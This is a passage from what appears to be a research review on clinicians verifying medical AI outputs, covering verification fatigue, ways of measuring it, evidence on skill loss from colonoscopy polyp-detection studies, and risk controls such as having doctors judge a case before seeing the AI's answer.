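Whether a scribe is a device depends largely on its intended purpose and the country. In the United States, software that only turns a conversation into a note can generally be treated as administrative. That is harder for the manufacturer to argue if the software also suggests a diagnosis or prescription. Message drafters are hard to classify because a reply to a patient often contains medical advice, even if the manufacturer sells the tool as a way to save typing. The Romanian clinicians were mostly using ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and Stoiacovici and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not govern such informal use.

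N93 applies only to medical devices. The tools whose outputs are hardest to verify, and which clinicians check many times a day, are often not medical devices, so their manufacturers do not have to analyse verification fatigue.

### Evidence of a decline over time

None of the clinical studies above compares how well the same clinicians caught errors early and late in their use of a tool. The studies show that checks fail, and sometimes that people check less when software helps them, but they do not show that checking gets worse over time. Ekstrom's six evaluations of scribes in real clinics followed users for between one month and about a year. The year-long evaluation covered about 2.5 million consultations, which should have been ample to reveal a decline if the researchers had measured how many errors clinicians caught.

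Software developers provide better data on change over time, because their reviews leave a public record. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects.

| | First tenth of each programmer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
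| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The programmers did not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The AI's submissions stayed about the same size, so easier reviews don't explain the rise in approvals of its code either. Yu and colleagues think the programmers probably became habituated, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that programmers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely.

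That argument is weak, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they accept that they cannot rule out real improvement in the code. A programmer's experience predicted approvals better than the date did, but the two rise together for every programmer, so their effects are hard to separate. Programmers also varied a lot around the average: 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

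The study did not count the bugs that reviewers let through, which is its most important limitation for a comparison with medicine. Approvals could have risen by 14.5 points while the detection rate stayed the same. Hospitals can reasonably treat the result as a reason to check for a similar effect after half a year, but not as an estimate of how much worse doctors get.

*Can Humans Detect AI?*, the only other study here that tracks performance over time, found no decline within a session. This doesn't really conflict with the other study's result, which covers months.

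### Measuring the decline with planted errors

When a clinician checks real outputs, nobody knows how many errors the clinician missed. A hospital can plant known errors among the outputs, with a safeguard to stop any missed ones from affecting a patient. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the clinician catches.

The hospital would look for fatigue within a day by comparing error detection in the first and last hours of reviewing, and for a slow decline by comparing, for example, the second and twenty-sixth weeks of use. It should assign the errors to hours and weeks at random, or a batch of unusually subtle ones in week 26 will look like fatigue. It should also have clinicians review some cases without AI in each period, to separate tiredness and skill loss from worse checking.

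The main difficulty is numbers. The approximate 95% margin of error for a detection rate *p* from *n* planted errors is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Spread over an eight-hour day, 50 errors would leave about six per hour, too few to be useful for most purposes.

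A hospital could usually detect a very large decline, such as a fall from 80% to 40% in the share of planted errors that clinicians catch, with about 25 planted errors in each period. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 in each period, and somewhat more in practice because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. That is too many for one doctor but feasible for a department, or for a manufacturer that combines results from several hospitals.

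Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may remove the very effect that the hospital wants to measure. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time. If somebody plants 50 errors among 1,000 outputs, about 6% are now wrong, and a doctor who keeps finding mistakes will probably start looking harder. At one planted error per 200 outputs the disturbance is smaller, but 50 errors then need 10,000 outputs. A department of 20 clinicians who each check 50 outputs a day would get there in ten working days. (Keeping checkers alert is an advantage if the hospital wants to use planted errors as a control, but a nuisance in a measurement.)

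### Review time, edit rate and eye tracking

Hospitals can collect other measures more cheaply, mostly from software logs. These are useful as warnings, but each can change for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

Review time is an obvious measure of verification fatigue, but an ambiguous one, because a doctor who gets faster may be careless or may have got better at the job. Logged times may also measure something other than the review itself. In the programming study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, although the researchers suspect that programmers were spending less time on inspection and that submissions were waiting longer in a queue. Very short review times are more convincing evidence. At the reading speed implied by the emergency department study, a final note of 203 words takes about 50 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs one after ten seconds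 has not read it all. The share of outputs that clinicians approve faster than anybody could read them would be a simple figure to monitor.

A falling edit rate could mean that clinicians have stopped checking or that the drafts have improved. A hospital could find out which by having someone compare a random sample of unedited notes with the recordings. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that editing varies by note section, specialty and clinician, so a hospital should compare clinicians with their own earlier records and not with each other. Similarity scores are of little use here because, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they usually give one figure for a whole note and don't show which content changed.

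For devices that give a recommendation, the equivalent is the rate at which clinicians disagree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for a decline in this rate as a possible sign of fatigue. The rate has the same ambiguity as the edit rate, but here a manufacturer who still has the old test cases can check whether the model's accuracy has changed. If accuracy is flat while disagreement has halved, improvement in the model is no longer a good explanation.

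Eye tracking records where a clinician looks and for how long. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, cite a study in which AI assistance significantly reduced the distance that endoscopists' eyes travelled while they inspected the bowel. They think this means that endoscopists wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. They could be right, but a shorter path might also reflect a more efficient search. Eye tracking needs cameras and calibration, and it doesn't detect when someone looks at the right information without taking it in, as the prescribing students did. It is probably more useful for explaining why detection has fallen than for discovering that it has.

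## Loss of clinical skill after long use of AI

Skill loss makes clinicians worse at doing their work without AI, a separate problem from the poorer checking caused by verification fatigue. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The direct evidence from patients comes almost entirely from colonoscopy, where one study found a sharp decline and two larger ones found none.

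### Skill loss and three similar changes

| Change | What happens | Example with the CT software |
|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | The clinician could once do the task well without AI and now does it less well | A radiologist misses small bleeds that she would have found three years ago |
| Never-skilling | A trainee doesn't acquire the skill because AI did the task from the start | A resident who has always read marked scans can't search an unmarked one |
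| Mis-skilling | The clinician learns a wrong habit from the AI's errors | A doctor comes to regard a certain faint bleed as normal because the software never marks it |
| Skill reallocation | The clinician practises one part of the task less and puts the effort into another | A radiologist searches less and spends the time judging which bleeds need surgery |

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls skill loss the most visible of these problems, because earlier assessments record what the person could do. When a trainee never acquires the skill, which is called never-skilling, there is no earlier performance to compare against. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare its residents with those who trained before the software arrived, and the two groups will differ in other ways too.

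Senior doctors can also be learners. Greengrass points out that a clinician with long general experience may have little or no mental picture of a particular disease. Clinicians who abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice showed automation bias, although Greengrass cites them as evidence of mis-skilling. To demonstrate mis-skilling, a researcher would have to show that they later made the same mistake without the AI.

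Van de Sande and colleagues proposed the idea of skill reallocation. If software reliably points out polyps, an endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They also think the Polish colonoscopy study shows that reallocation is already happening. That goes beyond the data, because the study showed a decline in one area but not the improvement in another that reallocation requires.

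### How AI use could weaken a skill

The most obvious cause of skill loss is less practice. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in precision medicine, describes accounts in which clinicians lose chances to repeat a task and correct their mistakes as they move from doing it to supervising it. Lenharo describes accounting staff who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A polyp detector removes much less practice, since the endoscopist still performs the whole colonoscopy and loses practice only in noticing polyps unprompted.

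Clinicians may also search less actively. In the eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' gaze travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov, the endoscopists also mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often with AI.

A shorter gaze path could reflect a narrower search, which is bad, or a slower one, which is good. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, describes a study of 18 endoscopists in which those who looked more at the edges of the view found more polyps. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that slow eye movements help, and that an endoscopist may not recognise a lesion unless her gaze stays on it for at least a tenth of a second. The Troya experiment compared gaze with and without AI, but did not test whether a habit persisted after months of use.

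A third possible cause is reduced feedback. If the software marks a polyp before the endoscopist notices it, she never learns whether she would have found it herself. But she learns something when the software marks a spot she had already passed over. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether a polyp detector will make endoscopists better or worse.

Finally, people who have used AI may do worse without it because they try less hard. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked through 12 problems with or without AI and then a few more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the later problems and skipped more. More people dropped out of the comparison group in the first experiment, which may have exaggerated the gap, but the researchers addressed this in later experiments. Twelve problems are too few for someone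 to lose a skill, so a doctor who does worse on a day without AI may still have the skill and be making less effort.

In the opinion article *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) describe reduced activity in brain areas for planning and memory. They acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling in healthcare is limited.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A higher ADR is associated with fewer later cancers, so hospitals use it to measure quality.

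Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prompted the letters by van de Sande and by Levartovsky. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so once the software was introduced, it was used on some days but not others. The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

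| | Before AI (795 colonoscopies) | After AI, with it switched off (648) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | −6.0 points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | Not significant (p = 0.071) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | Not significant (p = 0.92) |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 | Not significant (p = 0.35) |

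After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once AI was in use (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience (range 8 to 39). The paper's subgroups divide them by centre, specialty and sex, not by experience. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, wrongly says the rate fell especially among less experienced endoscopists.

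The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest, by 12.1 points from 39.7% at one and by 8.4 points from 29.4% at the other. Shazia Siddique concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that top performers may be at the greatest risk. But a centre with an unusually high rate in one quarter has probably been a little lucky, so its rate will tend to drop in the next quarter anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as regression to the mean.

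### Objections to the Polish study

The most serious objection is that the patients changed. The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist:

Detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one

Suppose half of an endoscopist's patients have an adenoma, and the endoscopist finds one in 56.8% of those who do. The detection rate is then 28.4%. If only 40% of the next quarter's patients have an adenoma, the rate drops to 22.7%, even though the endoscopist is as skilled as before.

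The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the later period (median age 59, compared with 62). In each period, the centres had not recorded a reason for referral for more than a third of patients.

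Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and whether the patient was at least 60. A single cut-off at 60 is crude because the condition becomes much more common with age. They also argue that the later group contained more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate. But sedation made almost no difference in their data, and the extra men would have raised the rate by only about half a percentage point.

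The results from colonoscopies done with AI also suggest that the patients changed. Endoscopists using the software found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems simpler, though the difference between the rates was not statistically significant after adjustment.

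The researchers interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI at all.

Zhou also notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. The endoscopists may have hurried because they had so many more patients to see. Sánchez points out that season is another possible explanation, because the study compared an autumn with a winter and had no earlier winter for reference.

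The endoscopists also had little exposure to AI. They averaged about 39 AI-assisted procedures each (734 in total), plus some in the excluded start-up period and any screening examinations. That seems unlikely to be enough to erode a visual skill built up over decades. It could more easily change how carefully they look when they know the software is off.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that skill loss is hard to reconcile with the secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. This is not very convincing for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. That measure varies so much between patients that the study would have needed about 1,800 colonoscopies in each period to detect such a fall reliably. The steady number of advanced adenomas is better evidence against a dangerous loss, though these growths are usually larger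 and so easier to see. Siddique finds it reassuring that cancer detection didn't fall, but 14 cancers are too few to conclude much from.

In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. They agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the decline might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more effort to spot and that the study left out. The study is reasonable evidence that detection fell, but much weaker evidence that the endoscopists lost skill.

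### The Yokohama study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. The hospital had installed AI polyp detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers excluded procedures by novices and matched patients on characteristics that affect detection, such as age and sex, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without.

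The researchers divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose detection rate before the software was introduced was at least 25%, and low detectors. They tracked each group on a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running score of successes and failures. In procedures without AI, high detectors improved over the three years and low detectors did not change significantly.

*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an early report of the same study, gives overall detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

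Three years is a more realistic test of skill loss than three months, but endoscopists may improve over that time for reasons unrelated to AI. The study had no group that never used the software, so it can't show whether they would have improved more without it. The editorial in *Endoscopy* adds that developers of the AI system were on the research team and that the results come from a single centre.

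Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists found more high-grade adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without AI. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports high-grade adenoma rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. These can't all be shares of patients, since the 31 cancers found without AI are only 1.3% of 2,356 patients. They are probably shares of the lesions found, in which case AI would lower the percentages simply by finding more small growths. The counts of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal, at 79 without AI and 72 with it.

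The two groups still differ in the number of cancers, at 31 and 16. The team replies that these tumours averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the patient groups probably differed in some way the matching didn't capture. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the study's other results. If the patients examined without AI had more disease, endoscopists had more to find, and their unaided detection rate would look better than it should.

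### A Norwegian trial in 2026

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful follow-up so far. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study and the early report from Yokohama. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The main measure, which doesn't require a laboratory result, was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

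| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after v. before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was in use. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced, although the team had expected a lasting improvement. Three of the experienced endoscopists had lower rates at the end than at the start, and three had higher rates.

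This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one. The lower limit for the experienced group, an odds ratio of 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and some inexperienced endoscopists performed very few procedures in the last phase (one did 14). Inexperienced endoscopists normally improve over two years, which could have hidden some loss.

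Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish endoscopists still used AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the decline may disappear once doctors stop relying on the software. But the Yokohama endoscopists also switched between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection didn't fall. The change in Polish patients is still at least as good an explanation.

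### Trainees

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, an article on lessons from aviation, describes never-skilling as a more fundamental concern for young clinicians than deskilling. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who wait for the software's marks will not develop the search patterns of good endoscopists.

The best-known study of trainees, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with polyp detection software and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed after training, all without AI.

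Endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also spent about a minute longer on inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught these endoscopists to look more thoroughly.

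Although this study included 6,000 patients, its evidence is limited because it compared only two groups of three endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. The paper cites detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%, so one talented endoscopist in the AI group could account for much of the five-point gap. The study does show that at least three people learned to find adenomas well while using AI from the start.

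Results from outside medicine are less encouraging. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% and those who did not averaged 67%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted help from an AI tutor improved students' performance during practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without AI. A version of the tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

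The type of help the software gives may explain the difference. A polyp detector marks a possible polyp and leaves the trainee to examine it, while a chatbot can give a finished answer. If so, never-skilling is a bigger risk with software that drafts diagnoses or reports than with software that marks images. No study of clinicians has compared the two kinds of software.

### Evidence from pilots

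Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how prolonged use had affected pilots' skills. According to Inside Science, the researchers first switched off the autopilot, then the display that tells pilots how to steer, and finally all the remaining automation.

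Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots' manual control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised them. But their cognitive skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers suggest that retaining such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is on.

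Spotting a polyp is a visual skill, and the pilots' visual scanning held up well, so their results don't imply that an endoscopist would keep her handling of the camera but lose her judgement. The comparison is loose, though, because instruments stay in the same place and a polyp can be anywhere. The closest medical equivalent to the pilots' weakened skill is perhaps diagnosis from a long history, where the doctor has to keep several possibilities in mind and revise them as results arrive. Nobody appears to have measured how that skill changes after years of using a language model.

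### Measuring unaided performance

A hospital can't infer how well clinicians perform without AI from their results with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who used AI did worse in the last stage than in the middle one, while those who didn't use it did better because they were still improving.

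The most direct way to measure skill loss is to compare how clinicians perform without AI on similar real cases before the software is installed and at intervals afterwards. The hospital has to collect the baseline data before installation because nobody can reconstruct it later. It also needs data from similar clinicians who don't use AI, to account for other causes of change. For example, if the detection rate without AI falls from 28% to 22% at clinics that have the software, and from 28% to 25% over the same months at clinics that don't, only three of the six percentage points are plausibly due to AI.

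**Sample size.** The number of procedures needed in each period, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance of detecting a fall that has really happened. For the Polish figures, p₁ is 0.284 and p₂ is 0.224, so:

n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 820

The Polish study had 795 procedures before AI and 648 after, which gives a power of about 75%, so it was a little small even with all the endoscopists combined. Each endoscopist contributed an average of only 42 procedures in the first period and 34 in the second. At 42 per quarter, one endoscopist would need nearly five years to reach 820 procedures for the first period, and another five for the second.

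With 42 procedures in one period and 34 in the other, the margin of error on one endoscopist's change is about 20 percentage points. A hospital that used such figures to decide who had lost skill would mostly be rewarding and penalizing endoscopists for chance variation.

**Interrupted time series.** Instead of comparing two averages, a hospital can plot the unaided detection rate month by month and fit a line with a possible break when the AI arrives:

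Rate in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 if AI is in use, otherwise 0) + d × (months since AI arrived)

Here *b* is the trend before AI, *c* is any sudden jump when AI is introduced, and *d* is the change in trend afterwards. A negative *c* would suggest an immediate effect, such as less effort on days without AI, and a negative *d* would suggest slow erosion. The model separates a decline that was already under way from one that began with the software. It needs many months of data before and after the introduction, ideally at least a year each, so that the same seasons can be compared. Three months on each side would give only three monthly points to fit each part of the line. The method also can't rule out the effect of another change in the same month, such as the suspension of a screening programme.

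**Cumulative-sum charts** update after every procedure, so they suit routine monitoring. A simple version starts at zero and uses a target adenoma detection rate, say 28%. The score rises by 0.28 when the endoscopist finds no adenoma and falls by 0.72 when she finds one. If her true rate is 28%, the score fluctuates around zero. If it has dropped to 22%, the score rises by an average of 6 points per 100 procedures.

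Chance can easily move the line by 4 or 5 points over 100 procedures, so a climb of 6 is weak evidence of lost skill. After 400 procedures, the expected climb is 24 and typical chance movement is about 9, so the loss is much easier to distinguish from chance. An endoscopist whose rate falls from 40% to 34% will still look excellent against a target of 25%, so a hospital that wants to detect skill loss should set the target from her own earlier rate.

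**Test sets.** Clinicians can also read a fixed set of scans or videos with known answers, once before the AI arrives and again every year. The cases stay equally difficult even if the hospital's patients change, and the hospital can count how many findings each person missed. But clinicians may remember cases, so the hospital needs several sets of equal difficulty and should vary which set each person gets first. People also try harder in a test, so a radiologist could score as well as ever and still search carelessly when the software is down.

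If a clinician's score on a test set holds steady while her unaided results with patients decline, she probably still has the skill but isn't using it fully. If both decline, loss of skill becomes the more likely explanation. Test sets suit radiology better than colonoscopy, because part of the skill in colonoscopy is steering the camera to see behind folds, which a video can't test.

### When losing a skill matters

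Doctors have given up skills before without much harm to patients. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, which people have adapted to. A calculator almost never makes an error of its own, so users don't need good mental arithmetic to check it. But medical AI makes errors regularly, and hospitals count on clinicians to catch them.

Outages may be the least important example of harm from lost skill, though they are the one usually given. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which polyp detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and the software is down for 100 of them. If unaided detection has fallen by 6 percentage points, endoscopists will miss adenomas in 6 more patients during the outages. Over the other 9,900 procedures, an 8-point gain means they will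 find adenomas in 792 more patients.

This calculation holds only if the software improves detection. In a trial of one system at Zhou's hospital, the detection rate was 40.1% with the system and 41.8% without it, and the experienced endoscopists in Pedersen's study didn't benefit either. Without a gain, nothing offsets any loss of skill. Many of the extra adenomas found in trials are also tiny, and nobody has yet shown that finding them prevents cancer.

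AI errors matter more because they happen on ordinary days. In the CT example, serious harm tripled when the doctors caught half as many of the software's misses. The harm to patients is the same whether the doctors have stopped looking carefully or can no longer recognise a small bleed. The distinction matters a great deal to the hospital, because a reminder to look carefully might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

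Skill loss could also make clinicians worse at checking AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people used AI to help them judge claims over several weeks. They did better while they had its help, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week. The participants weren't clinicians, and something other than AI use may have caused the decline. Still, a doctor who loses skill in this way may not realise it, because she would notice fewer of the software's mistakes.

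Manufacturers depend on the same skill. To test a new version of the CT software, they need to know which scans contain a bleed, so they usually ask experienced radiologists to read the scans without the software. If later radiologists have never learned to search an unmarked scan, the errors they share with the old software will end up in the answers used to test the new version.

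## Which risk controls work

ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among risk controls, with information and training last, but the strength of the evidence doesn't follow that order. Experiments with physicians, mostly using written cases, give some support to workflow changes and to a warning light based on other AI models. Most advice on preserving clinicians' skills is still expert opinion.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI

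One design control is to withhold the AI's result until the doctor has recorded her own answer. Radiologists call this second-reader use. They read the whole scan before the software shows its marks. In concurrent use, the marks are on the screen from the start.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians who saw AI advice after making their own first diagnosis were more accurate than those who saw it from the start or worked without AI. They also distinguished correct from incorrect advice better than those who had it from the start. However, the physicians had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a ward.

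A 2026 trial gave a less favourable result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could then revise their answers.

| | Average score |
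|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

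This counts against having doctors judge first, but the AI's second opinions weren't independent. Physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyse the case by itself first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. A manufacturer could prevent it by running the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

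Everett and colleagues also didn't plant errors in the advice. GPT-4 did well on these cases, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. The trial therefore can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

Other comparisons are weaker. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors who diagnosed before using the AI agreed with it more in the end than six who used it throughout, and the six were no less accurate. But all five were specialists, while three of the six were residents. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) found higher sensitivity for lung nodules on CT with AI, in both second-reader and concurrent use. Second-reader use added an average of 78 seconds per scan and concurrent use saved 11, but both estimates were uncertain enough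 that either use may not have changed reading time.

The main drawback of having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded six who hadn't followed instructions. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. Over 20 such cases a day, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes. A hurried doctor might also enter any plausible answer just to unlock the AI's.

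Judging first may also slow skill loss, because the doctor practises the task without help on every case. These experiments didn't measure that effect.

### Showing advice only when it should help

A device could also stay silent when its advice is likely to do more harm than good. Suppose a clinician is right alone with probability *h*, and the AI is right with probability *a*. She accepts a share *G* of good advice when she was wrong, and a share *B* of bad advice when she was right. For a yes/no decision, if her errors and the AI's are independent:

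Gain from showing advice = (1 − h) × a × G − h × (1 − a) × B

The advice helps only if:

a > h × B ÷ [h × B + (1 − h) × G]

The clinician in the earlier 200-scan example was right 75% of the time alone, with *G* at 0.6 and *B* at 0.3. The AI improves her accuracy only if it is right more than 60% of the time. For a colleague who is right 95% of the time and responds to advice in the same way, it has to be right more than 90% of the time. An AI whose accuracy falls between those thresholds could therefore help the first clinician but make the second less accurate.

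*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues for advisers that adapt to the individual in this way. Showing advice only to junior doctors would be simpler but looks unwise. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

To use the formula, a hospital needs each clinician's record on similar cases. These records take time to collect, and clinicians may not want their employer to have them. Selective advice could also cause the omission errors it should prevent, if the device withholds advice because it is unsure and the doctor reads the blank screen as "nothing found". The screen would have to state that the AI has given no opinion. The support for selective advice comes mainly from calculations like this formula.

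### Giving whole cases to the AI or the clinician

If cases are divided between the AI and clinicians, clinicians do not have to check every output. The AI might clear plainly normal scans alone, while clinicians read the rest. Clinicians might also handle certain cases without the AI, such as those of patients with implants that were rare in the manufacturer's tests.

The best figures come from mammography screening in Germany, where software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal but radiologists still read them all. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calculates the results if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would have missed the cancers that only the radiologists caught, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's (confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%) and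 its recall rate 15.0% lower.

This calculation used real patients, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did before. They might read them better, because if nearly all the cancers are in the remaining 43%, cancer would be more than twice as common in the mammograms they read, which should make it easier to stay alert. They might also get worse at recognising normal variation, since the AI would handle most of the normal examinations.

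The division creates a new hazard because no clinician would see a cancer that the AI had cleared. A hospital would need to have clinicians read a random sample of the cleared examinations, and cancers are so rare that a small sample would find very few of the AI's misses. Radiologists in the German programme already spent less time on examinations tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for unclassified ones. That may have been sensible, but it means the human check being given up was fairly quick.

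### Prompts and warning lights

Protective measures leave the task unchanged and try to catch errors. One example is a cognitive forcing function, which makes the user stop and think, for instance by requiring a reason before she can accept the AI's answer. Doctors used such techniques before AI, including the "diagnostic time-out", a deliberate pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

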